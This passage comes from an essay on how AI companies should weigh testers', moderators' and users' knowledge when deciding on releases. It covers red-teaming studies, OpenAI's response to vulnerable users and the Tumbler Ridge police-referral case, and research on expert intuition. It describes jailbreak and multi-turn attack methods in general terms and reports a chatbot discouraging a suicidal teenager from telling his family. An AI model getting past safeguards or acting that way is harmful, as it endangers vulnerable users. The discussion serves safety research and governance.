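The end of the sheep restrictions offers some support to both sides. For decades, officials asked whether each animal's radioactivity was below 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. New international guidance prompted Britain's Food Standards Agency to ask instead how much radiation a person would receive from eating the lamb. The average estimate was under a tenth of the usual reference level of one millisievert a year, so the agency removed the controls. The change of question led to this decision, as Jasanoff and Wynne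 would expect. But specialists proposed the new question and did the calculations, and Nisbet reports that earlier discussions with farmers and others had favoured keeping the monitoring.

The question "Is this model safe to release?" needs the same scrutiny. A company that takes it to mean "Will the model explain how to make a nerve agent?" will ask chemists. If the worry is that lonely teenagers will stop talking to their friends, the company should ask teenagers, parents and school counsellors, and a chemist's opinion is worth no more than anyone else's. Collins and Evans can help the company choose people once it has settled on a question, but they are much less help in noticing a question it has left out. People outside the company may be most useful for noticing those omissions.

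### Prejudice and missing words

People with relevant knowledge may fail to convey it. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two ways this can be unjust. One is *testimonial injustice*, in which prejudice leads a listener to believe a speaker less than the speaker deserves. In Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, for example, a white jury convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, because it will not take his word over a white woman's.

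*Hermeneutical injustice* happens when people cannot make sense of their experience, or explain it to others, because society lacks the concepts they need and people like them have had little part in shaping the ones it has. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor had repeatedly molested her. The term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use, so when she applied for unemployment benefit she could give only "personal reasons" for leaving, and she lost her claim.

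A contractor's warning could fail in either way. A manager might dismiss it because it came from a low-paid worker in another country. Or the contractor might notice that a chatbot encourages people to cut off their families, but the reporting form might only have boxes for violence, sexual content and self-harm. Adding a box for "something else" would help with the second problem but not the first.

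Disbelieving a tester is not always unjust, though. A committee that hears a vague worry from a well-paid senior researcher and decides against her may be right, or may be mistaken without being prejudiced. One rough check for prejudice is whether the company would have followed up the same remark, with the same evidence, from one of its own engineers.

### What contractors, moderators, data workers and users know

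Contracted red-teamers have contributory expertise in finding faults, at least in the areas where they have worked. A native speaker of Tagalog who can get a model to write a convincing scam in that language has found a fault that an English-speaking safety team would probably miss. But a contractor who sees only one language or one list of keywords cannot judge whether the model is safe overall. A successful attack still deserves attention even when a novice finds it, because someone else can repeat it.

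Content moderators, who review what people post or type and decide whether it breaks the rules, know how abuse looks in practice. They learn which slang and euphemisms people use to get round a rule and which rules nobody can apply consistently, so they are well placed to judge whether a planned safeguard will work. They are less reliable judges of how common a problem is, since they mostly see material that a user or an automated system has already flagged.

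Data workers write, label and rank the examples that companies use to train and test models. They know how much guesswork went into the labels, but they may never see the finished product, so they have no special insight into how it behaves. Cumbrian farmers similarly learned how uncertain official measurements could be by watching officials test their sheep. One recalled that 13 or 14 animals failed a test, but only three failed when the official tested them again. If two data workers regularly disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and a company's safety score depends on such labels, the people approving the release need to know about the disagreement.

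Users are harder to classify because there are so many of them. Collins and Evans treat cars and personal computers as a special case, in which ordinary users have expertise because a design's success depends on how well it works for them. Chatbots belong in the same category. A blind person who uses one to read her post knows which mistakes she can catch and which will cost her money. But each user knows mainly their own case. Other people are harmed by a model without using it, such as a woman whose former partner uses it to write threatening messages. She cannot rate the model's responses, and the company will not hear from people like her unless it looks for them.

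### A voice, a vote or a veto

All four groups can have knowledge relevant to a release, and that is enough to earn them a voice. In Cumbria, farmers spoke and scientists carried on regardless. To avoid repeating that, somebody who can act on a warning has to consider it and reply. The effort is small compared with the damage from a failed launch. A company can't talk with every user, but it can talk with a varied sample and with organisations that represent people at particular risk.

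On a technical question, such as whether a safeguard works in Tagalog, it makes sense to give votes to people with contributory expertise in that question, whether or not they are employees. On whether the benefits of a release justify the remaining risk, the case for giving users a vote is that they will bear some of that risk. Collins and Evans point out that people can appoint someone else to represent their interests but not to exercise their skills. An advocacy group could therefore vote on behalf of disabled users, but a manager who has never attacked the model could not vote in place of a red-teamer.

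Expertise alone is a weak basis for a veto. A contractor who shows that a model gives workable instructions for a weapon has established an important fact, but not what the company should do about it. If the company has already decided that such a failure blocks a release, the contractor only needs a say in whether the failure is real. Without such a rule, a veto would let a contractor who knows one part of the model well overrule everyone else on matters the contractor may know nothing about.

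The better argument for a veto is based on consent. A patient can refuse to join a drug trial without knowing any pharmacology, because it is her body. Users can also refuse a chatbot, unless their employer or school requires it. The woman receiving the threatening messages has no such choice. Any claim she has to stop a release rests on the harm she faces, not on what she knows about the model, and she would need a regulator or a court to enforce it.

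## What testers and safety staff learn before and after a release

The problems a tester can warn about depend on what her job allowed her to see. If she had two days with the model, or her manager told her to look for only one kind of fault, a say in the release decision is of little use to her.

Two interview studies give some idea of what testers and safety staff learn before and after a release. Ren and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in China, but used the first two to settle their questions and the other 15 as the formal study, so some of their counts are out of 15. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of hostile prompts for testing language models. They searched public repositories for such collections and invited 76 of the people behind them, of whom 22 agreed. Fifteen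 of the 22 were PhD students, and only three came from industry. One interviewee said the field was about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so at least some of the interviews probably took place in 2024. Neither study follows the testing of a frontier model at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Why a red team may find little

Ren and colleagues describe three ways in which an organisation can weaken its own red team, which they call resistance, inertia and mediocrity.

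People resist findings that would be expensive to act on, which is likely when red-teaming starts only after the software is built, as eleven interviewees said it did. One contractor said that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win to save trouble later. The contractor whose leaders furiously stopped his team's attacks had been testing weather-prediction software. His team had got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI system, and the defenders could not fix the flaw because it was in the system's basic design.

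Inertia is harder to spot because nobody has to object. One interviewee said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, and so test what the developers have already defended against. Another said his manager told the team to use their imaginations and avoid any attack already described online, since the engineers would have fixed it. Unless someone else tries those attacks, no one will find out whether the engineers did fix them.

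Outside expertise can have a similar effect. Psychologists helped one company develop an AI therapy service and supplied questionnaires that were sound in a clinic. But users often felt confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot sent them, and the company had to shorten the questionnaires. The psychologists knew about therapy but had little experience of how people behave with a chatbot.

Ren and colleagues use "mediocrity" to mean doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. A risk specialist who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst offender and the safest company would give customers a poorer product.

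Red teams also tend to be small and junior. One government project had six junior red-teamers and 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days reading or viewing disturbing material. One woman said that her managers had gradually moved the testing for AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered more "stable" and less likely to quit. This is one person's account, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women. If testers quit because the work makes them ill, the company loses what they learned.

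Not every employer behaved this way. When people trying out the therapy service showed signs of distress, the team met them in person and arranged for a counsellor to take over. Still, the interviews show that a red-team report can lack serious findings for several reasons. The model may be robust, or the testers may have had a boss who wanted them to fail. Someone who reads only the report cannot tell which.

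### Too little time, and a model that keeps changing

Even a well-treated tester has to choose what to leave out. *Red-teaming*, an essay by a practising red-teamer, describes the choice between breadth and depth. Suppose a team has a fixed period to find out whether a model will help with cyberattacks. It can spend the whole time on one technique, such as the "open redirect", in which a link to a trusted website sends the victim somewhere else. It will then know a lot about that technique but not whether the model would build a fake login page. Or it can try many techniques briefly and perhaps miss a weakness that only appears after hours of work on one of them. *Red-teaming* says that results are still roughly proportional to effort, so a shorter test has to cover fewer subjects or cover them in less depth.

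These exercises also have no settled standards. Two teams can test the same model with different access, scope and deadlines, which makes their findings hard to compare. If one outside group reports a weakness and another doesn't, the second group may have had less time, or may have tested a version with different safeguards.

Frequent updates make the shortage of time worse. ChatGPT users received a new version of GPT-4o in late March 2025, another on 25 April, GPT-5 in August and a further update in October. These dates come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The dates don't show how many hours anyone spent testing each version, but a tester who needed a month to get to know the March version would have finished at about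 the time its replacement arrived. For the April update, engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful, so someone who tested an early candidate may never have used the one OpenAI released. The outside red-teamers who tested successive versions of GPT-4o over several months in 2024 could at least see which faults appeared and disappeared.

### One prompt or a long conversation

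Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, 19 of whom tested models with single prompts, sending one request and deciding whether the answer was harmful. Only three studied longer exchanges, although several of the others acknowledged that these mattered. A model that refuses a direct question about making a bomb may give detailed instructions if the user conceals the purpose over several turns.

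Single-prompt tests are popular at least partly because they are manageable. A thousand prompts produce a thousand answers, which someone can score by the end of the week. In a conversation, what the user types next depends on the model's last reply. If a user had only three possible responses at each of 20 turns, there would be 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different conversations. No team can try them all, so it needs some sense of which ones matter. People who have had many long conversations with the model are the most likely to have that sense.

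Safeguards have turned out to be less reliable in long conversations. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The model could have passed a test that sent one message about suicide and checked the reply for a hotline number.

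That October, the children's media charity Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, said it still could not pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI published the following April, says that a message may seem harmless alone but become worrying as part of a pattern, within one conversation or across several, and that the company has strengthened ChatGPT's ability to recognise such patterns.

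### The list of harms

Testers also rely on somebody's idea of what counts as harm. People who reuse an existing collection of prompts usually adopt its categories, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that they rarely questioned those categories. People who build their own collection have to choose which harms to include. One researcher concentrated on illegal activities because he considered them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another, who was building a test for prejudice against stigmatised groups, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Both choices are defensible, but a company that later runs the tests may not know about them.

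Testing in only one language can also miss problems. One interviewee asked a model in English and in Chinese whether using a mobile phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. The English answer said it would inevitably ruin his vision, and added sarcastically that going blind now would save trouble later. The Chinese answer told him to stop worrying and carry on. Nobody would list this question as a dangerous prompt, and a tester who read only one language would have missed part of the problem. Another interviewee pointed out that "that's a good question" is an ordinary reply in English but sounds strange in Korean, so even a correct translation can have the wrong tone.

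All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red-teaming language models. One of them said that only a professional could judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate. OpenAI's panel of biologists for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent shows that a large company can fill this gap, but it is harder to know which experts to invite when nobody has yet thought of the harm.

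### What automated testing adds

In automated red-teaming, software writes the attacks, often by having one model prompt another, and a classifier or another model judges the replies. Twenty of the 22 people in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues saw red-teaming as a search through the enormous number of possible prompts. Their usual measure was the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted.

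The attack success rate depends heavily on which prompts are in the test. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts are rewordings of a single request, which the model always refuses, and the other ten are different requests, all of which it grants. The attack success rate is 10 per cent, even though the model granted ten of the eleven distinct requests. An interviewee who used BeaverTails, a popular public collection, said that most of its harmful requests restated the same few actions.

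Automation's great advantage is volume. One interviewee helped to run a competition that produced more than two million interactions, far more than the organisers could have hired people to read. Software can also repeat earlier attacks on a new version of a model, in many languages overnight, which partly makes up for testers' habit of moving on to new attacks. It may find within hours a rare but easily recognised fault that a person would probably never see, such as a model revealing a password once in 50,000 conversations.

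Judging the results is more difficult. One interviewee used three automated judges because the simplest only searched for harmful words, and it often flagged harmless answers and missed harmful ones. Some answers begin with a refusal and then provide what the user wanted. Others contain invented bomb-making instructions that would not work. A judge that counts any engagement with the question as a failure will exaggerate the danger, but checking whether the instructions are accurate requires some knowledge of chemistry.

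Ren and colleagues interviewed 15 people in their main round. Eleven hoped for good automated tools but didn't rely on the ones they had, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to the work. One said that robots lacked the emotional capacity to understand harmful content. This complaint is probably less valid now, because language models have become much better at following context. By April 2026, OpenAI was using reasoning models and older tools such as blocklists to look for dangerous activity in ChatGPT. It still sent flagged conversations to trained staff, saying that automated systems may not fully capture a user's intent.

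People and software also work well together. A contractor in China noticed that convincing misinformation was worth using against a model in large quantities, but he had very little of it, so he had ChatGPT write many versions of each piece. His whole team adopted the method and took the lead from the defenders in the exercises.

Software is weakest at finding problems that nobody has named yet. In the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, one researcher set out 22 categories of risk in advance and tested each, while another read what real users had done to a chatbot and then sorted it into six types. The 22 categories make it easy to compare models, but they can miss a harm that nobody expected. Sorting afterwards can reveal such a harm, though another researcher might have sorted the same material differently. The failures of OpenAI's long-task model came to light only in use, which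 suggests that people still need to examine what happens in real use, even with better tools.

Testers' own reactions, which automated attacks don't provide, can also be informative. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside red-teamers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the testers thanked it more often than before, and that some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The new voice prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being, conducted with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study covered survey answers from more than 4,000 users and a month of daily ChatGPT use by 981 people.

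The voice made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes, perhaps because heavy use harmed them or because unhappy people used it more. The testers' farewells were a good reason to study attachment to the chatbot, even though the voice was not the cause.

### What OpenAI's staff knew about vulnerable users

Some OpenAI employees had worried about users becoming attached to chatbots long before ChatGPT. In 2020 the company sold developers access to its language model, and one customer was Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed the companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings, according to Steven Adler, who then worked on safety at OpenAI.

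Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Sometimes it replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff then debated, in memos and on the company's messaging system, whether Replika should be allowed to use the technology. Krueger and some others thought this was risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content".

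Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back had carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She said this in 2025, when OpenAI already faced five wrongful death lawsuits, and people often remember their warnings as clearer than they were. But her tests dated from 2020, and she could point to specific replies from them. Those replies were good evidence that a model could give dangerous answers to people in distress, though they could not show how often a much later model would do so or how many users it would affect.

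OpenAI responded to the debate by banning adult content, but the ban addressed only some of the concerns. Someone can become dependent on a chatbot, or get dangerous advice from it about food, without exchanging any erotic messages. In early 2025, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, material showing the sexual exploitation of children. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The team best placed to see what was happening to users therefore had no instructions to look for what Krueger had tested five years earlier.

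OpenAI's first signs of trouble came in March 2025, in emails to Sam Altman, its chief executive, and other leaders. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his senior staff to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the messages had put this new behaviour "on our radar". This is an odd way for a company with hundreds of millions of users to learn about them, because it depends on people writing to its leaders while experiencing delusions.

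Employees had relevant knowledge that the company had not asked them for. In June, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave an internal talk about making ChatGPT safer for vulnerable people. Afterward, colleagues came up to him at lunch or sent him messages. Some described the difficult experiences of relatives and friends and offered to help.

OpenAI later began to search for conversations about suicide and self-harm. After releasing GPT-5, it examined a sample and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, since many of these people would have been ill anyway. They also don't show how common these signs were before OpenAI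 made its model less flattering. But the company could have made such an estimate earlier if it had told anyone to look for them.

### The police report that OpenAI did not make

Safety staff sometimes see a warning sign but disagree about what it means. This happened at OpenAI in June 2025, in a case that ended in a mass shooting. Staff had to decide whether to tell the police about one user. The model was already in service and nobody was proposing to withdraw it, so this was not a release decision. But it shows what can happen when people who have read the evidence must fit their judgement to a written threshold.

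On 10 February 2026, a shooter attacked a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attack killed eight people and injured 27, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company's vice president of global policy confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered a ban and a referral to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned the user but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral.

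The letter doesn't mention a disagreement, but The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the Canadian police after the user described scenes of gun violence over several days. Other outlets' summaries differ on who made the final decision. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police about* (2026) attributes it to the group of staff, whereas The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes it to management. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026) summarises the province's claim that reviewers had recommended telling the police and leaders had declined. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, leaders overruled the reviewers, whereas Fortune's version would mean that the people who had read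 the conversations were themselves divided and decided not to tell the police.

OpenAI's stated reason for a high threshold is privacy. Many people write to ChatGPT about violence because they are frightened by the news, angry with someone or working on a novel. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 accounts are flagged for violent content and that ten of the users will go on to attack somebody. If reviewers recognised nine of those ten and wrongly suspected one in a hundred of the others, they would report nine dangerous people and about a thousand harmless ones to the police. Dangerous users are bound to be a small minority, so even very good reviewers would report many innocent people. Soon after the shooting, Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that more openness from AI companies would be a better response than more reports to the police.

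However, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user might pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, she said, the company would have referred the account. Work on these changes had begun several months before her letter, and so before the shooting. But nothing in the letter suggests that anyone had gone back to the accounts that reviewers had closed under the old rules. The company also didn't discover the shooter's second account until after the police had named the shooter.

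Altman apologised to the town in April. The province says that one telephone call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). It might have, but that would have depended on what the police did over the following eight months. The province's attorney general also says that OpenAI has refused to hand over the shooter's conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without those conversations, outsiders cannot judge whether the reviewers missed something obvious or faced a difficult case.

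OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests. One case the company cites as a success is still in dispute. A farmer in Brazil spent 54 days in custody, accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

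The company has promised a public report on its safeguards every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing any particular figures. To judge the new threshold, outsiders would need to know how many of the people the company referred had posed no danger, and how many of those its reviewers cleared later hurt someone.

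## When an expert's unexplained judgement deserves trust

The OpenAI reviewers who read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages had to predict whether a stranger would become violent. For almost a century, researchers have compared people's predictions about human behaviour with those of simple formulas, and the formulas have usually been at least as accurate.

### The case for formulas

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 prisoners released on parole. Burgess, a researcher, took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, crime and number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

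By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons, and the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed them in a book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In "clinical" prediction a person judges the evidence, while in "statistical" prediction a formula or table combines it in the same way every time. The statistical method did as well or better in every study. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes one in which counsellors predicted the grades of new university students. The formula used only an aptitude test and the student's school grades. The counsellors also had several other tests, an eight-page form and an interview. Their predictions were as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

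*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than people on average. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) counts 63 studies in which formulas did clearly better, eight in which people did, and 65 with no real difference. In most of the studies, the people had more information than the formula. Grove and Meehl looked for something that the eight studies favouring people had in common, hoping to find a field in which clinicians excelled, and found nothing. The clinicians' experience also made little difference.

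Inconsistency explains much of this. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each part of the test and turned those weights into a formula. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same weights every time. Similarly, a classifier trained on a tester's labels might judge a chatbot's tone more reliably than she does, at least for answers like the ones she labelled.

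### What the comparisons leave out

All these studies compare ways of combining facts already recorded, so they don't show who is better at noticing a new kind of fact. Grove and Meehl would let a formula include a skilled clinician's rating, or a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn". In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, many of the formula's 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions. The formula correctly predicted the outcome for 85 per cent of the patients who failed to improve, while the psychiatrists' overall forecasts did so for 49 per cent. A company that followed Meehl would therefore still use the tester's unease, but record it in a standard form and give it a fixed weight.

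Meehl's evidence also counts against executives in the launch meeting who dismiss a tester's hunch, then discuss a dozen evaluation scores and form an overall impression. They are making a clinical judgement too, even though they have numbers in front of them. In 128 of the 136 studies, clinical judgement did no better than a formula.

But an AI company would struggle to build a formula as good as the ones in those studies. Kahneman and Klein say that a formula needs the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. The Illinois study had parole outcomes for 3,000 prisoners. An AI company has far fewer releases to learn from, its models keep changing, and people disagree about what counts as a bad outcome. An evaluation can precisely measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but the refusal rate doesn't measure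 how much harm the model will do.

More recent work suggests a compromise. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* combined studies of tools for judging risks to children. It measured accuracy as the chance that a tool ranked a child who had a bad outcome above one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Purely statistical tools averaged 0.662, while tools that guide a professional's judgement with a structured set of tested items averaged 0.751. These averages come from different studies, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison on the same cases, but they suggest that a professional can still make the final judgement if the procedure is disciplined enough.

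### Firefighters and nurses

The psychologist Gary Klein studied people who had no time to use a formula. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience. Each described a difficult incident, and the interviewers then went back over it, looking for moments when the commander could have done something else. Across the interviews they found 156 such moments. The commanders had compared two or more options in fewer than 12 per cent of them. In more than 80 per cent, they had recognised the situation as a familiar type and known what to do.

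According to Kahneman and Klein, the commander then imagines carrying out the plan, adjusts it if he foresees a problem, and turns to another plan only if he can't fix the first. Chess masters work in a similar way, using an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns they recognise at once.

The interviews show how commanders made decisions but not how often they were right. The commanders were also recalling events from memory, and some fire departments chose which officers the researchers could speak to. Still, an individual case can show how this kind of recognition can help. Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* describes a lieutenant at a house fire who noticed that the fire was not responding as similar fires had. When it became quieter, he knew this wasn't normal, though he did not yet know why, and decided not to take any chances.

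Nurses in intensive care units for newborns provide better evidence. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Kahneman and Klein report that researchers took the nurses through particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had never appeared in the medical literature, so a formula built from the textbooks of the time would have missed them. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

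Doctors' feelings that "something is wrong" have a weaker record. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* describes a study of children whose illness seemed mild when a doctor examined them. Acting on gut feeling could have caught two of the six serious cases that doctors missed, but would also have raised 44 false alarms. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a sense of alarm did not significantly predict serious bacterial infection, although a sense of reassurance helped rule it out.

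A much larger study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections in England. Clinicians who had a bad feeling about a child were more likely to prescribe antibiotics or refer the child to hospital. But after the researchers adjusted for symptoms and other related factors, the feeling was not associated with whether the child came back to the doctor. The feeling may have mostly reflected signs already in the notes, such as pallor and fast breathing. Or the treatment may have worked, which would make a correct alarm look like a false one. An AI company faces the same problem when it fixes a model in response to a warning, because nobody then finds out what the original model would have done.

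### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman, who became famous for studying errors of intuition, made such errors himself as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure. He and Klein spent several years working out when people should trust professional intuition, and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus in the wider field that expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions.

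Kahneman and Klein name two conditions for trusting an expert's unexplained judgement. The environment has to contain cues that a person can notice and that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person also needs enough practice to learn those cues, with quick and clear feedback. Burning buildings probably give some warning before they collapse, so a fire commander can learn the signs. The public has no such cues for predicting share prices, because investors would already have acted on them. The cues don't have to be infallible. A skilled poker player often loses a hand but still learns which bets are good.

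Misleading feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but didn't wash his hands between patients, so his hunches kept coming true because he was infecting the patients himself.

Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it often depends on how well the evidence fits together, and flimsy or repetitive evidence can fit together well. A launch committee can therefore learn little from how certain a tester sounds. It has to ask how skilled she is at the particular task, since professionals are often good at one part of their work and bad at another. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

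### The broken leg

Meehl recognised that a person may know something decisive that the formula leaves out. If a formula gives Professor X an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but we then learn that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast, we should ignore the formula.

Grove and Meehl warn that experts far too often think they have found a "broken leg", an exceptional fact that justifies overriding a formula. A hip cast is easy to verify, and everybody knows how it affects a trip to the cinema. When a parole board ignores a formula because a prisoner seems to have changed, both the change and its effect on his behaviour are much less certain.

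They support this with arithmetic. Suppose a person and a formula both make yes-or-no predictions about the same cases. They disagree in a share *d* of cases, and the person is right in a share *q* of those disagreements. Exactly one of them is right each time they disagree, so the person's overall accuracy minus the formula's is *d*(2*q* − 1). If they disagree about 200 cases out of 1,000 and the person is right in 90 of them, the formula is right in the other 110 and makes 20 more correct predictions overall. Since people rarely beat formulas overall, the people must usually have been wrong in at least half of the disagreements.

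This argument doesn't rule out good overrides. Many disagreements with a formula happen because the expert has weighed the same facts inconsistently, and these may outnumber the cases in which the expert has spotted a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They suggested that experts might do best to overrule a formula occasionally, when the reason is very clear.

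A repeatable transcript in which a model gives working instructions for a weapon is close to the broken-leg case, because anyone can check it and a good average score on other questions doesn't make it less dangerous. A feeling that the model is "off" is far from that case. The imagined tester found that a model praised drafts she presented as her own and criticised the same drafts when she said they came from strangers. Her finding falls between the two, because the fault is easy to confirm but the harm it will do is uncertain.

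However, Grove and Meehl set a high standard for trusting expert judgement because they were defending formulas with a good record. A release committee usually has no such formula, so when it rejects a tester's hunch, it is often just preferring its own hunch.

### Which of a tester's judgements to trust

Finding a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, meets both conditions fairly well. A red-teamer sees the model's reply within seconds, changes a few words and tries again. Similar tricks often work on similar models, so she can learn the patterns. If an experienced red-teamer says that a safeguard feels weak, the company should give her time to break it. But she doesn't learn whether the model's answer is correct just by getting the model to give it.

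Someone who has read thousands of a chatbot's answers can also learn to notice a change of tone, and the company can check whether she has. A colleague could show her 50 pairs of unlabelled answers, with one answer in each pair from the old version and one from the new, and ask her to pick the new one. She would get about 25 right by guessing, so a score of 40 would be strong evidence that she can tell the difference. The test would take an afternoon. It wouldn't show that the new tone is bad for users, and feedback on its effects may take months to arrive and be hard to interpret.

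*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) found that some people who build products with language models use "vibe checks" to decide what to test more formally. One had a systematic scoring method but said that it was still ultimately "based on vibes". *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that the qualities users think benchmarks miss are largely the ones they look for in their own informal tests. It argues that people's reliance on these tests implies that the tests capture something valuable. This is plausible, but reliance is weak evidence of value, since clinicians kept relying on their intuition for decades while formulas equalled or beat it.

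Predicting a catastrophe meets neither condition. A tester who fears that a model will help someone start a pandemic has no past AI-assisted pandemics to learn from. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that the task itself was impossible. The tester's gut feeling about a pandemic therefore deserves little weight as a forecast, and so does an executive's gut feeling that everything will be fine. The company would do better to consider how bad the outcome would be and what it would cost to guard against it.

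An expert's predictions deserve less trust when a model is unlike any earlier one. Experienced firefighters may never have had the chance to learn how a skyscraper burns when the heat shielding on its supports is damaged. A tester who knows every version of a chatbot is in a similar position when the company gives her a model that works alone for days. But Kahneman and Klein regard recognising an unfamiliar situation as a sign of real expertise, so the company should take her more seriously when she says the model isn't like the others than when she says it will go wrong. It should then test the model further, since evaluations designed for the old models may also be out of date.

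Testers can also get misleading feedback. If engineers fix a jailbreak by blocking its exact wording, the red-teamer may try it again, see a refusal and wrongly conclude that the weakness has gone. A model's replies also depend on what the user writes. A suspicious tester, like the typhoid doctor, might cause the result she expects by asking hostile questions, and then take the model's stiff, evasive answers as proof that she was right. The company can check for this by asking someone who hasn't heard her suspicions to test the model too.

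### Errors that practitioners bring with them

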